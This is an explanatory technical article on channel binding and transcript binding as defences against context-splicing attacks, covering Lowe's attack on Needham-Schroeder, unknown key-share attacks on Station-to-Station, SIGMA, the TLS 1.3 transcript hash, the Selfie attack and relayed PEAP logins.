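# Channel binding and transcript binding as defenses against context-splicing attacks, from TLS to language-model agents

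## How binding a proof of identity to its context works

Channel binding and transcript binding are network security techniques that tie a proof of identity to the session in which a party gave it. They defend against context-splicing attacks, in which an attacker takes a genuine proof from one session and uses it in another, where it means something the party didn't intend. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything or break a cipher. In channel binding, the proof covers a value that identifies the protected connection, while in transcript binding it covers the whole sequence of messages that set up the session. Both techniques are mainly used in protocols such as TLS, which protects web traffic. A related problem has since appeared in language-model agents, which read text from many sources and act on instructions they find there. An instruction can be genuine but come from someone with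 no authority over the agent, or belong to a different task.

### Credentials, keys and handshakes

A credential is whatever a party uses to show who it is, such as a password, a secret key or a signed token. Sending a secret is risky because anyone who records it can send it again, so many protocols use challenge and response instead. The verifier sends a nonce, a number that Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, describe as "used only once". The other party returns an answer that only a holder of the secret could compute from the nonce. A recorded answer will not work later because the next challenge uses a different nonce. *Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives the example of a car immobiliser. The engine controller sends a random number to a chip in the car key, the chip encrypts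 it with a secret key shared with the controller, and the engine starts if the answer is right.

Carmakers had extended the radio range so that a car would unlock when its driver walked up with the key in a pocket. Thieves could now break in without a recording, by placing one relay beside the car and another at the owner's front door. The relays carried the car's fresh challenge to the key inside the house and the key's genuine answer back. The nonce ensured that the answer was new, but nothing in the answer depended on where the key was. Vehicle thefts in the UK rose by 56% in 2017 and by a further 9% in 2018, a rise that the chapter links to keyless entry.

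A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find a second message with the same value. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that a party computes from a message and a shared secret key; someone without the key cannot produce the right tag. In public-key cryptography, each party has a public key and a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with B's public key, but only B can decrypt it. Only B can sign a message with B's secret key, and anyone can check the signature with B's public key. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name.

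A Diffie-Hellman exchange lets two parties agree on a secret over an open line. Both know a large prime p and a number g. One party picks a secret x and sends g^x mod p, and the other picks a secret y and sends g^y mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p. Both arrive at g^(xy) mod p, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute from the two numbers on the line. But neither party learns who is at the other end, so an attacker in the middle can run one exchange with each side and read all the traffic while relaying it.

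TLS combines these tools in a handshake, the opening round of messages that sets up a connection. The current standard is Rescorla (2026), *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*. In the ordinary case it describes, the client sends a nonce and its half of a key exchange, and the server replies with the other half. The server then sends its certificate, followed by a signature and a MAC, each covering the entire handshake so far. In practice the signature covers a transcript hash, a hash of all the handshake messages in order, so a signature from one handshake is not valid in another. The server always authenticates itself, but client authentication is optional, and many users prove who they are only afterwards, with a password or token sent through the finished connection. Much of the trouble in later protocols starts from using one mechanism to protect the connection and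 another to identify the user.

All this has to work against an attacker who controls the network. Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder with a computer on every communication path, who could alter, copy and replay messages and send false ones. They acknowledged that this view might seem extreme but considered it the only safe one. Researchers often also assume that the cryptography is perfect, as Delignat-Lavaud, Bhargavan and Pironti do in *Verified Contributive Channel Bindings for Compound Authentication*, so the attacker cannot decrypt a message without the key or guess a nonce. A protocol that fails under these assumptions has a flaw in the design of its messages.

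### The Needham-Schroeder protocol and Lowe's attack

Needham and Schroeder's public-key protocol failed in this way. It is meant to assure an initiator A and a responder B of each other's identity. Four of its seven messages fetch the parties' public keys from a server, so only the other three are needed once both parties have the keys. Below, Na and Nb are nonces that A and B choose, and {...}Kb stands for text encrypted with B's public key.

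1. A → B: {Na, A}Kb
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka
3. A → B: {Nb}Kb

In message 1, A sends B a fresh nonce, Na, and A's own name. Only B can decrypt this message, so when Na comes back in message 2, A knows that B is responding. Message 2 also carries B's nonce, Nb, and only A can decrypt that message. When Nb comes back in message 3, B concludes that A is responding.

Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that B's conclusion does not follow. The attack interleaves two runs. In one, A opens an ordinary session with I, the intruder, who is also a legitimate user of the network. In the other, I poses as A to B. The table's rows are in chronological order.

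| Run 1: A talks to I | Run 2: I poses as A to B |
|---|---|
| Message 1, A → I: {Na, A}Ki | |
| | Message 1, I → B: {Na, A}Kb |
| | Message 2, B → I: {Na, Nb}Ka |
| Message 2, I → A: {Na, Nb}Ka | |
| Message 3, A → I: {Nb}Ki | |
| | Message 3, I → B: {Nb}Kb |

I decrypts A's first message, which was addressed to I, re-encrypts the contents for B and sends them in A's name. B replies with both nonces, encrypted for A. I intercepts the reply but cannot read it, so I forwards it unchanged to A, who is expecting a message of that form. A checks that it contains Na and returns Nb encrypted with I's key. I decrypts this message and sends Nb to B, who then believes that A has set up a session, although A has never tried to contact B.

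Besides misleading B, the attack lets the intruder I forge later messages from A. Earlier authors had suggested that A and B could include the two nonces in later messages to prove their origin, since only A and B should know them. After the attack, the intruder knows them too. Lowe points out that if B is a bank, I can send it the two nonces with an order to transfer £1000 from A's account to I's.

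The attack works without breaking any cryptography. B correctly reasoned that A had recovered Nb from message 2, since only A could have done so. B's mistake was to infer that A wanted a session with B, when A had given its answer in the session with I. In a follow-up paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe ran the protocol through a model checker, a program that searches every sequence of events in a small model of a system. The checker confirmed that A is always right about who is answering, and it found the attack on B's side. By then the protocol had been in print for 17 years, and someone had published an incorrect proof of it.

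Lowe's attack requires A to open a session with I willingly, as people do when they log in to websites that strangers run. *Breaking and Fixing Token-based Web Authentication* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2016) describes the attack in those terms: if A logs in to a malicious server I, then I can log in as A at B. Needham and Schroeder's list of the intruder's powers does not mention that the intruder might be someone A chooses to deal with, so one could argue that their protocol met the threat it was designed for, but that defence is less convincing now that people log in to such sites every day.

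Lowe's repair adds B's name to message 2, which becomes {B, Na, Nb}Ka. When the intruder I forwards this to A, A finds B's name where I's should be and stops before releasing Nb. Lowe presents the change as an instance of a principle that Abadi and Needham published in 1994, that a message should explicitly name a party whenever its meaning depends on that party's identity. Needham had partly applied this principle in 1978. The original paper explains that the key server's reply in its companion protocol must contain B's name, because an intruder could otherwise change the name in the request and leave A talking to somebody else. However, the paper did not include B's name in B's reply to A.

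Lowe at first only conjectured that the repaired protocol was secure, and left aside attacks that exploit properties of the encryption method. The model checker then found no attack on a system with one initiator and one responder, and Lowe proved by hand that an attack on any larger system would imply an attack on the small one. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, later replaced the idealized encryption in such proofs with real schemes, and the repaired protocol remained secure.

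### From one attack to a class of attacks

A context-splicing attack moves a valid authenticated message from the session where it was created to another session where it means something else. Varieties of the attack have separate names in the literature. In a relay attack, the attacker forwards one party's genuine answers to a third party, who then mistakes the attacker for that party. The car thieves did this with radio signals. In an unknown key-share attack, two honest parties end up with the same key, but at least one of them is wrong about whom it shares the key with.

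Relaying is routine in online fraud. A fake banking site can ask a customer for the one-time code on their phone and pass it to the real bank within seconds. The US standards agency NIST therefore does not count any code that a person types in as resistant to phishing in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). NIST explains that typing in a code does not bind it to the session.

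Running the login inside TLS does not prevent this by itself. Suppose a user connects over TLS to a malicious server M and starts to log in, and M opens its own TLS connection to the honest server S and forwards the login messages. Both connections are secure, and the login method may be secure on its own, but S still accepts M as the user. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this credential forwarding and attribute it to the fact that researchers had studied and verified the protocols in isolation, while applications combine them. With channel binding, the user's software includes an identifier of its connection to M in the login. S has the identifier of its own, separate connection with M, and Bhargavan and colleagues show how S detects the attack because the two identifiers do not match.

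*On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels* (Williams, 2007), an Internet standards document better known as RFC 5056, states the idea in general form. It defines channel binding as a way to rule out a man-in-the-middle when two parties authenticate at one network layer and leave the protection of their traffic to a secure channel at a lower layer. The motive was partly speed. Network hardware can encrypt traffic efficiently at a low layer, but little information about users is available there. Applications can identify their users, but encrypting everything a second time would be inefficient. An application can safely leave encryption to the lower layer only if it can confirm that the channel ends at the party it has just authenticated. With the same confirmation, even a channel with no authentication of its own, such as a bare Diffie-Hellman exchange, becomes useful.

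Williams distinguishes two types of binding value. A unique binding identifies one connection and no other, at any time. An end-point binding identifies only an endpoint of the channel, for example by the server's certificate, and stays the same on all of that endpoint's connections.

### Three conditions for a binding

Whether a binding stops context splicing depends on three conditions:

1. The value differs whenever the contexts differ.
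2. The proof covers the value.
3. The verifier compares the value with its own copy and refuses a mismatch.

The 1978 protocol fails the first condition. Message 2 contains nonces that look like session identifiers, but the attacker, I, copied Na from one run into the other, so both runs had the same value. The name that Lowe's repair adds to message 2 differs between the two runs whatever I does. The name is encrypted, and A, who verifies message 2, knows which name to expect.

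RFC 5056 puts the first condition in practical form by requiring that a man-in-the-middle not be able to easily force the bindings of one channel to match those of another. It gives the session ID in older versions of TLS as an example of a value that looks suitable but isn't, because the server assigns it. A man-in-the-middle can wait for the real server to assign an ID and then give the same one to the victim. The RFC also requires a unique binding to cover the key exchange, the negotiations, and any authentication that helped set up the channel.

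How much the binding values of two connections must differ depends on what an attacker could gain if they matched. An end-point binding distinguishes a connection to M from a connection to S, which is enough to stop a plain relay if M has no certificate that passes for S's, but it can't distinguish two connections with the same endpoints. The standard gives the example of NFS, a protocol for shared file storage, on a computer with many users. The server has authenticated each user over one connection and bound the results to that connection. Another user then opens a second connection to the server, which has the same binding value, and cites the reference number of someone else's authenticated session. Unless the server requires a new login, it will accept the impostor as any user it has already authenticated from that computer.

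The second condition rules out sending the value alongside the proof, because a middleman who can rewrite messages would replace the client's value with the one the server expects. RFC 5056 therefore requires the authentication mechanism to at least protect the integrity of the binding. In NIST's example, the client signs the channel identifier together with the answer to the challenge, and the verifier must check the signature. According to NIST, this defeats even an impostor who has obtained a certificate in the real server's name, because the impostor's connection to the user is still different from the one to the real server.

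The standard is lenient on the third condition. Applications must verify that both ends see the same binding, and authentication software must report a failure to the application, but the software only "may" refuse to authenticate on a mismatch. The standard allowed this because some login mechanisms can encrypt the session themselves. In 2007, the plan for SASL, a widely used login framework, was to use the binding result only to decide whether they should. If the binding succeeded, the application would rely on the channel below. If it failed, the application could keep the login mechanism's encryption, which a middleman cannot read. A password or token login that produces no key of its own has no such fallback, so a server that detects a mismatch and continues lets the attacker in.

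## Signed key exchange: unknown key-share attacks and the TLS 1.3 transcript hash

In a Diffie-Hellman exchange without authentication, two parties agree on a shared key, but neither learns who the other is. If each party signs the public values they exchanged, a man in the middle can no longer pass off its own values as an honest party's. But the two parties can still hold the same key and disagree about who shares it.

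### Signing only the exchanged numbers

Suppose Alice is a customer of Bob, a bank. Both use the prime p = 23 and the base g = 5, which are far too small for real use but make the arithmetic easy to check. Alice picks the secret 6 and computes 5^6 mod 23 = 8. Bob picks the secret 15 and computes 5^15 mod 23 = 19. Below, sigA(...) is Alice's signature on the values in brackets and sigB(...) is Bob's.

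1. Alice → Bob: 8
2. Bob → Alice: 19, Bob, sigB(8, 19)
3. Alice → Bob: Alice, sigA(19, 8)

Alice computes 19^6 mod 23 and Bob computes 8^15 mod 23. Both get 2, from which they derive the session key. Each party signs the other's number as well as its own so that an old signature can't be reused in a new exchange. If Alice signed only her own number, 8, an attacker who learned her secret, 6, could send the 8 and the old signature to anybody and impersonate her.

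The protocol looks sound, but Krawczyk (2003), in *SIGMA*, labels it "badly authenticated DH" and recounts an attack that Diffie, van Oorschot and Wiener discovered. Eve controls the line and is also a customer of the bank. Eve lets the first two messages pass and replaces the third with this one:

3. Eve → Bob: Eve, sigE(19, 8)

Eve's signature is valid because she saw both numbers, and signing the number 8 doesn't require knowing the secret 6. Alice has checked Bob's signature and correctly believes that he holds the key, but Bob believes he shares that key with Eve.

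Eve never learns the key, so she can't read or forge anything that Alice and Bob send under it, but Bob takes Alice's messages for Eve's. In the example that Krawczyk repeats from the original paper, Bob is a bank. Alice sends him digital cash, encrypted and authenticated under the session key, and he credits it to Eve. If Bob replies with Eve's balance, Alice will think it is her own. This is context splicing, as in Lowe's attack, except that the attacker learns no secret. Alice's messages are genuine and were made for a session with Bob, but Bob accepts them as part of a session with Eve.

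Krawczyk calls this identity misbinding, and others call it an unknown key-share attack. It violates a requirement he calls consistency: if two honest parties end up with the same key, each must believe that the other is its peer. Designers often overlook this requirement, perhaps because the usual definitions allow the attack. According to the patent *Method for preventing key share attacks*, a protocol can be vulnerable to the attack and still provide "implicit key authentication", the assurance that only the named peer could know the key. By definition, that assurance applies only when the named peer is honest, so it doesn't cover Bob's session, where the named peer is Eve.

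### Station-to-Station and the attacks on it

Diffie, van Oorschot and Wiener published a repair in 1992, the Station-to-Station protocol. It keeps the same signatures but encrypts them under the session key, K.

1. Alice → Bob: 8
2. Bob → Alice: 19, Bob, {sigB(8, 19)}K
3. Alice → Bob: Alice, {sigA(19, 8)}K

The idea was that only someone who knows K can produce a signature encrypted under K. Eve doesn't know K, so she can't replace Alice's signature with sigE(19, 8).

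However, Eve may not need a new signature, because Alice's name is outside the encryption. Some certificate authorities don't check that applicants hold the secret key for the public key they submit. As Krawczyk showed, Eve can get such an authority to certify Alice's public key under Eve's name, and then change only the name in message 3. Bob decrypts the signature and checks it with the public key in Eve's certificate, and it passes because that key is Alice's.

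Encrypting the name as well does not reliably help. Many ciphers combine each bit of the message with one bit of a pseudorandom pad, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. In ASCII, the letter A is 01000001 and the letter E is 01000101. If Alice sends her name as an encrypted A and Eve flips the third bit from the right in the ciphertext, Bob decrypts an E. Eve can do this without knowing K, so a message that decrypts sensibly doesn't prove that its sender knew K.

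A MAC is better suited than encryption to proving knowledge of a key. The 1992 paper included a variant that replaced the encryption with a MAC over the signature, though it was meant for places where export controls ruled out strong encryption. Eve's duplicate certificate also works against this variant, because the MAC covers Alice's signature but not her name.

Blake-Wilson and Menezes (1999), in *Unknown Key-Share Attacks on the Station-to-Station (STS) Protocol*, found an attack on the MAC variant that works even if the certificate authority checks that applicants hold their secret keys. It uses a freedom in RSA, a common signature scheme. An RSA signer has a public modulus N, a public exponent e and a secret exponent d. The signature on a message with hash h is s = h^d mod N, and anyone can check that s^e mod N = h.

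Suppose the hash is 17 and Alice's signature is 52. Eve intercepts message 3 and looks for a new key under which 52 is also a valid signature on 17. Eve can use the modulus 77, because 17^7 mod 77 = 52. The secret exponent is then 7 and the public exponent is 43, and the signature verifies because 52^43 mod 77 = 17. Eve holds the secret key and so passes the authority's check. Eve then replaces the certificate in Alice's message, leaves the signature and MAC unchanged, and forwards the message. With numbers of realistic size, finding the secret exponent is normally infeasible, but Eve chooses the modulus and can build it from primes that make the calculation easy.

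Krawczyk concedes that the practicality of this attack is debatable, and Eve must obtain a certificate while Bob is waiting for message 3. But the attack rules out any proof that the protocol is secure with signature schemes in general. Adding the signer's name to the signed text doesn't stop it, since Eve can look for a key that produces the same signature on a text with Eve's name in it.

Another variant included the shared secret in the signed data, so Alice signed (19, 8, 2). Photuris, an early candidate for protecting internet traffic at the network layer, used this design. With RSA, Eve can sign the same values without knowing the 2. Anyone can apply Alice's public key to Alice's signature and recover the hash of (19, 8, 2), so Eve does this and signs the hash herself. She needs no irregular certificate. Photuris could also encrypt the messages, which blocks this simple version of the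 attack, though Krawczyk knew of no security proof even for that mode.

### Binding the key to a name

The Station-to-Station variants were meant to prove to Bob that somebody knew the key, but none of them tied the key to Alice's name. The most direct remedy, which resembles Lowe's, is for each party to sign the intended recipient's name along with the two numbers, as in an ISO protocol. Alice sends her name with the 8, and Bob returns sigB(8, 19, Alice). To make Bob think the session is with Eve, Eve must change the name in the first message, but then Bob signs (8, 19, Eve) and Alice rejects the signature. If the parties signed their own names instead, Eve could sign (19, 8, Eve), and the original attack would work again.

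The ISO protocol has a security proof, and Krawczyk saw no need for another protocol unless the parties want to hide their identities. The working group for IPsec, the standard for encrypting traffic at the network layer, wanted to allow this. A phone that announces its owner's name on every network lets an eavesdropper track the owner. In the ISO protocol, each party needs the other's name before it can sign, so both must give their names to someone who has not yet proved their identity. Each party also receives a signed record from the other that the conversation took place.

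Krawczyk proposed SIGMA ("SIGn-and-MAc") to the working group in 1995. Each party signs the two numbers, as in the flawed protocol, and adds a MAC on its own name. The MAC key, Km, comes from the shared Diffie-Hellman secret but is independent of the session key.

1. Alice → Bob: 8
2. Bob → Alice: 19, Bob, sigB(8, 19), mac(Km, Bob)
3. Alice → Bob: Alice, sigA(19, 8), mac(Km, Alice)

Eve can still sign (19, 8), but she now also needs a MAC on the name Eve. Computing it requires Km, which she can't derive without the shared secret. Alice's MAC doesn't help her because it covers the name Alice. A duplicate certificate, or an RSA key made to fit Alice's signature, fails for the same reason.

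The signatures are still necessary because, without them, an attacker in the middle could run a separate exchange with each side, learn both shared secrets and compute the required MACs. Each party's signature authenticates its Diffie-Hellman value, and its MAC binds the resulting key to its identity. Since neither party has to sign the other's identity, one of them can withhold its own until the other has proved who it is. With encryption added, SIGMA can hide one party's identity even from an active attacker, but it can hide the other's only from eavesdroppers, because one party has to reveal its identity first. IPsec's key exchange protocol, IKE, adopted the design and became a standard in 1999.

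### How TLS 1.3 binds the whole handshake

These protocols are only a cryptographic core. Real protocols also negotiate versions, algorithms and other options, and Krawczyk warns designers to authenticate all of these too. In TLS 1.3, the signature and the MAC each cover every handshake message sent before them. Rescorla cites SIGMA for the design and analysis of this kind of exchange.

The transcript hash of messages M1 to Mn is Hash(M1 || M2 || ... || Mn), where || joins messages end to end. The hash includes each message's header, which gives its type and length, but excludes alerts and the headers of the lower-level records that carry the messages. If the server rejects the client's first message and asks for another, the hash of the rejected message replaces it in the transcript, so the server doesn't have to store the message while it waits.

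In an ordinary handshake, the transcript starts with ClientHello and ServerHello, which contain the nonces and the Diffie-Hellman numbers. The server's remaining options come next, followed by the authentication messages. Certificate contains a party's certificate, CertificateVerify its signature, and Finished its MAC.

| Message | Key used | Last message covered |
|---|---|---|
| Server's CertificateVerify | Secret key for the server's certificate | Server's Certificate |
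| Server's Finished | MAC key from the server's handshake secret | Server's CertificateVerify |
| Client's CertificateVerify, if the client uses a certificate | Secret key for the client's certificate | Client's Certificate |
| Client's Finished | MAC key from the client's handshake secret | Client's CertificateVerify, if there is one |

In each case the coverage begins at ClientHello. The signature in CertificateVerify is on a string with four parts:

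1. 64 space characters
2. a context string, either "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify" or "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify"
3. a zero byte
4. the transcript hash

With a 32-byte hash, the signed text is 130 bytes long. The spaces guard against attacks when the same key is also used with older versions of TLS. In those versions, the server signed a text that began with the client's 32-byte nonce followed by its own, so an attacker acting as the client could choose the first 32 bytes of the signed text. The 64 spaces fill the positions of both nonces. The context string prevents a server's signature from being accepted as a client's, or as a signature from another protocol that uses the same key.

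The Finished message contains an HMAC of the transcript hash, which by then covers the certificate and the signature. Since the certificate names its owner, this MAC serves the same purpose as the MAC on the name in SIGMA. Suppose Alice logs in to the bank with a client certificate, and Eve tries to substitute her own certificate and signature for Alice's. Alice's are encrypted under keys that Eve doesn't have. Even if Eve could replace them, the bank would compute Finished over a transcript containing Eve's certificate, and Alice's MAC would not match.

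The transcript also enters the keys. TLS 1.3 mixes its input secrets into a chain of three: the Early Secret includes any key that the parties shared beforehand, the Handshake Secret adds the Diffie-Hellman result, and the Main Secret follows from that. It then derives every working secret from a secret in the chain, a label and the transcript hash of some of the messages:

working secret = F(chain secret, label, Hash(M1 || M2 || ... || Mn))

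F is a keyed function whose output changes unpredictably with any of its inputs. For the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, the messages are ClientHello through ServerHello, and the label is "c hs traffic" for the client or "s hs traffic" for the server. For the keys that encrypt application data, the messages are ClientHello through the server's Finished. The nonces in the two Hello messages differ in every handshake, so two connections get different keys even if they start from the same secrets. If an attacker alters a Hello message in transit, the client and server derive different keys and can't decrypt each other's next messages.

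The application keys and the exporters that some channel bindings use do not depend on the client's certificate, which arrives after the server's Finished. The client's Finished does cover that certificate. The secret used to resume the session later depends on the whole handshake through the client's Finished. When the client reconnects, it proves that it knows a key derived from that secret by sending a MAC, called a binder, that covers the new ClientHello. The binder ties the new session to the old one and to the certificates exchanged there. All of these guarantees depend on nobody being able to find two transcripts with the same hash.

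RFC 9846 replaced RFC 8446, the 2018 specification of TLS 1.3, in July 2026, as the RFC Editor announced in *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). IANA's registry of binding values, *Channel-Binding Types*, already cites RFC 9846 in its entry for TLS exporters. Rescorla describes the new document as a minor update that keeps the version number and works with existing software. Its changes include forbidding the negotiation of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 and clarifying which hash function applies when the parties use a pre-shared key or the server rejects the first ClientHello. None of the technical changes it lists alters what the signature, the MAC or the keys cover. The document renames the "master" secrets to "main" secrets, but the key derivation labels still contain "master" because changing them would make old and new software compute different keys.

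Late in the editing, the working group debated whether to ban parties from reusing a Diffie-Hellman number across connections. One participant in the *WG Consensus Call* of March 2026 preferred the existing advice against reuse to a ban. Sandy wrote in *AUTH48*, the thread for final corrections, that there was consensus for the ban and that the editors' draft had incorporated it by April. Reuse has little effect on binding, because the nonces already make each transcript unique, but it weakens forward secrecy, the assurance that a later theft of secrets will not expose earlier traffic.

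### Keys without names

RFC 9846 also warns of two situations in which both sides can agree on the whole transcript and still be wrong about each other. One arises when a party authenticates with a raw public key, which has no certificate around it, or with a self-signed certificate that contains no useful name. Suppose Eve registers Bob's public key in a directory as the key of her own device. A client that wants to reach Eve's device looks up the key and connects, and Eve diverts the connection to Bob. Bob proves that he holds the right key, so the handshake succeeds and the client thinks it has reached Eve's device. This is the duplicate-certificate attack on Station-to-Station again, and the Finished MAC doesn't prevent it because the transcript contains no name for the MAC to cover.

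An application that treats the public key itself as the identity has no separate name to get wrong. For applications that store names separately, Rescorla gives two remedies. When only the server authenticates, it can check the server name the client asked for, so Bob would notice a request meant for Eve's device. Otherwise, the parties can use an extension that puts a hash of an externally asserted identity into the handshake, where the signature and the MAC cover it.

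### The Selfie attack on pre-shared keys

The other warning concerns external pre-shared keys, which are secret keys that two parties agreed on outside TLS. Small devices and private networks can use them instead of certificates. The handshake then contains no Certificate or CertificateVerify message, and the parties authenticate by proving they know the key. nadim.computer's *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019) gives the usual reasoning that only the client and the server know the key, so each can be sure it is talking to the other.

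Drucker and Gueron showed in *Selfie* (2019) how this can fail when the same machine acts as both client and server, as proxies and peer-to-peer nodes do. Alice and Bob share one key and use it for connections in either direction. Mallory controls the network but does not know the key.

1. Alice's client sends Bob a ClientHello, with a label for the shared key and a binder computed from it.
2. Mallory sends the message back to Alice, where Alice's server receives it as a connection from Bob.
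3. Alice's server knows the key, finds the binder correct and answers with its ServerHello and Finished.
4. Mallory returns the answer to Alice's client, which checks the MAC and accepts it as Bob's.
5. Alice's client sends its own Finished, which Mallory again returns to Alice's server.

Alice has now opened a connection to herself. Both ends identify the other as Bob, who may be switched off. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated this on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, with a simulated network switch that swapped the source and destination addresses on Alice's packets and sent them back to her. Mallory can't read the traffic, but Alice may carry out commands she meant for Bob. Suppose Alice and Bob each keep a copy of a file, and Alice tells Bob to delete his. Alice's own server receives the command and deletes the copy she meant to keep.

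The transcript hash works as designed here. It is unique to the connection, the MACs cover it, and both ends confirm that they have the same value. But the transcript doesn't record which machine is the client and which is the server, so nothing in it distinguishes this handshake from an honest one between Alice and Bob.

Krawczyk had described a similar problem in a four-message version of SIGMA, where an attacker could complete an exchange with Alice by sending each of Alice's messages back. Krawczyk proposed marking the MACs differently in each direction, using separate keys for the two directions, or having Alice check that the other party's Diffie-Hellman number was different from Alice's own. TLS 1.3 has separate client and server keys, so a client would reject its own Finished message if an attacker sent it back. In Selfie, though, a real server answers with the server's keys and a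 fresh Diffie-Hellman number. None of the three defences would stop this, because they distinguish the client's messages from the server's but don't identify whose server is answering.

Several groups published formal proofs about TLS 1.3 while it was being designed. *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* (Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas, 2021) traces the discovery of Selfie to a gap in those proofs. Drucker and Gueron found the attack surprising given the proofs, and extended one of the models to state the missing assumption. Kobeissi was less surprised, writing in the mailing-list message *selfie attack* (2019) that the earlier work had concentrated on different attacks with much more damaging consequences. The proofs' conclusions were correct for the case they described. Rescorla writes that external keys are meant for exactly one client and one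 server, and if Alice only ever acts as the client with a given key, no server of Alice's will accept it. But nothing in the protocol enforces this assumption, and operators of a network whose nodes all connect to each other have good reason to break it.

The problem gets worse when more machines share a key. If Alice, Bob and Carol all have it, Mallory can divert Alice's connection from Bob to Carol, and Alice will take Carol for Bob. For all such cases Rescorla refers to two later documents, RFC 9257 and RFC 9258. RFC 9257 tells operators to restrict each external key to one client and one server unless they take other precautions. Applications can exchange the names of both parties over the connection after the handshake, or they can use the importer defined in RFC 9258, which derives a new key from the shared one and a context string. The application can put the names of the intended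 client and server into that string. When Alice's client connects to Bob, it uses a key derived for "client Alice, server Bob". If Mallory sends the connection back to Alice's own server, that server needs a key derived for "client Bob, server Alice", so the binder doesn't verify and the handshake stops.

The importer does not protect group members from each other. Carol has the original key and can derive the one for "client Alice, server Bob", so a dishonest Carol, or somebody who has broken into her machine, can still impersonate Bob.

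## Relayed logins: PEAP in 2002 and Windows NTLM

Organizations often run an older login method inside a TLS connection because they have already issued the passwords or SIM cards it uses. Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg (2002), in *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols*, showed that the combination can be less secure than the old login alone. Asokan, in *Man-in-the-middle attacks in tunneled authentication protocols*, calls this "a rather obvious flaw", yet it affected at least six protocols proposed as internet standards.

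### A phone login inside a Wi-Fi tunnel

The group's main example is PEAP, a protocol for logging in to wireless networks. It builds on the Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP), which carries many kinds of login in a common message format. The access point passes EAP messages between the client and an authentication server without needing to interpret them. PEAP first sets up a TLS tunnel in which only the server has a certificate, and the client logs in through that tunnel. The server then derives a session key from the tunnel's master secret and sends it to the access point, which uses it to protect the client's wireless traffic.

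The login inside the tunnel can be AKA, which third-generation mobile phones use. The SIM card and the phone company share a secret key. The company sends a random challenge and a value that proves the challenge came from the company. The phone checks that value and returns a response, and both sides derive fresh session keys. AKA therefore authenticates both parties, and TLS is also sound. The attack needs a device that can act as a Wi-Fi client to the authentication server and as a mobile network to the victim's phone.

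1. Mallory opens a PEAP tunnel to the authentication server. The server proves its identity, but Mallory doesn't have to.
2. The server asks through the tunnel who is logging in. Mallory, posing as a mobile network, asks Alice's phone the same question and passes on the answer.
3. The server obtains a challenge, the expected response and the session keys from Alice's phone company. It sends the challenge into the tunnel, and Mallory forwards it to the phone.
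4. The phone verifies that the challenge comes from the phone company and returns the correct response.
5. Mallory sends the response through the tunnel. The server accepts it and gives the access point a session key derived from the tunnel's master secret, which Mallory has.

Mallory is now on the network in Alice's name. Mallory never learns the AKA keys that Alice's phone and the phone company have, but the wireless network doesn't use those keys.

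Asokan and colleagues trace the problem to the inner login, which cannot detect whether it is running inside a tunnel. Alice's phone would give the same response to a mobile network as it would inside PEAP, so Mallory can use a response from one in the other. TLS provides values that would identify the tunnel, but the phone's response doesn't cover any of them. Asokan and colleagues call this kind of tunnelling a step backwards for a login as good as AKA.

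*Security Protocols* (Christianson, Crispo and colleagues, 2005) includes a later version of the paper and a transcript of its discussion at a Cambridge workshop. Ross Anderson asked whether the attack would still work if people's TLS certificates did their job. Asokan replied that the attacker, Mallory, doesn't pretend to be a TLS server. Mallory connects to the real server as an ordinary client and impersonates a network only to the phone, where there is no TLS. Jari Arkko, who had helped write the specification for running AKA over EAP, asked why anyone would put a tunnel around such a strong login. Asokan answered that a framework like EAP hides the individual logins from the tunnel's designers, and that some of them want the tunnel to conceal the user's identity.

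The problem also occurs outside wireless networks. Asokan and colleagues point out that a website taking logins over TLS has the same weakness if the login method also works over an unprotected connection.

### Binding the login to the tunnel

Asokan, Nyberg and Niemi (2003) consider three repairs in their workshop slides, *Man-in-the-middle in Tunnelled Authentication*. Operators could forbid using the same credential both inside and outside tunnels, but a phone user would then need a second SIM card for Wi-Fi. The tunnel could also authenticate the client, but a client that can authenticate this way has little need for the inner login. The remaining option is to bind the login to the tunnel cryptographically.

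Puthenkulam, Lortz and colleagues (2003), in *The Compound Authentication Binding Problem*, worked out such a binding for PEAP. The authors were from Intel and Microsoft, and Puthenkulam and colleagues had published a first draft in October 2002, the month in which Asokan's group began to warn the designers of the affected protocols. Let T be key material from the tunnel and S the session key that the inner login produces. The client and the server each compute a compound key C, and from it two MAC keys:

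C = F(T, "Intermediate PEAP MAC key", S)

K1 = F(C, "PEAP Server B1 MAC key", Ns)

K2 = F(C, "PEAP Client B2 MAC key", Nc, Ns)

F is a keyed function like the one in TLS 1.3's key derivation, and Ns and Nc are fresh 256-bit nonces from the server and the client. If several logins run in the tunnel one after another, the first step repeats, with C in place of T and the next login's key in place of S. When the inner logins have finished, the two sides exchange two more messages through the tunnel:

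1. Server → client: Ns, with a MAC on the message under K1
2. Client → server: Nc, with a MAC on the message under K2

Mallory has T but not S, and so can't compute K2 or answer the server. Mallory can't get the answer from Alice's phone either, because the phone has S but not T. The server detects that the second MAC is missing or wrong and withholds the session key from the access point.

The login itself stays unchanged, unlike in RFC 5056's form of channel binding, and the two ends of the tunnel prove afterwards that they also hold the login's key. The login had to stay unchanged because the purpose of the tunnel was to keep using logins that were already on millions of devices.

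Asokan and colleagues call a check like this explicit binding. In implicit binding, the parties derive the session key from both T and S, so an attacker who gets through the login can't use the connection. Puthenkulam and colleagues suggest this as an addition but think it is probably not enough alone. The server would still record a successful login by Alice, and Alice would notice a problem only when she couldn't decipher the incoming data.

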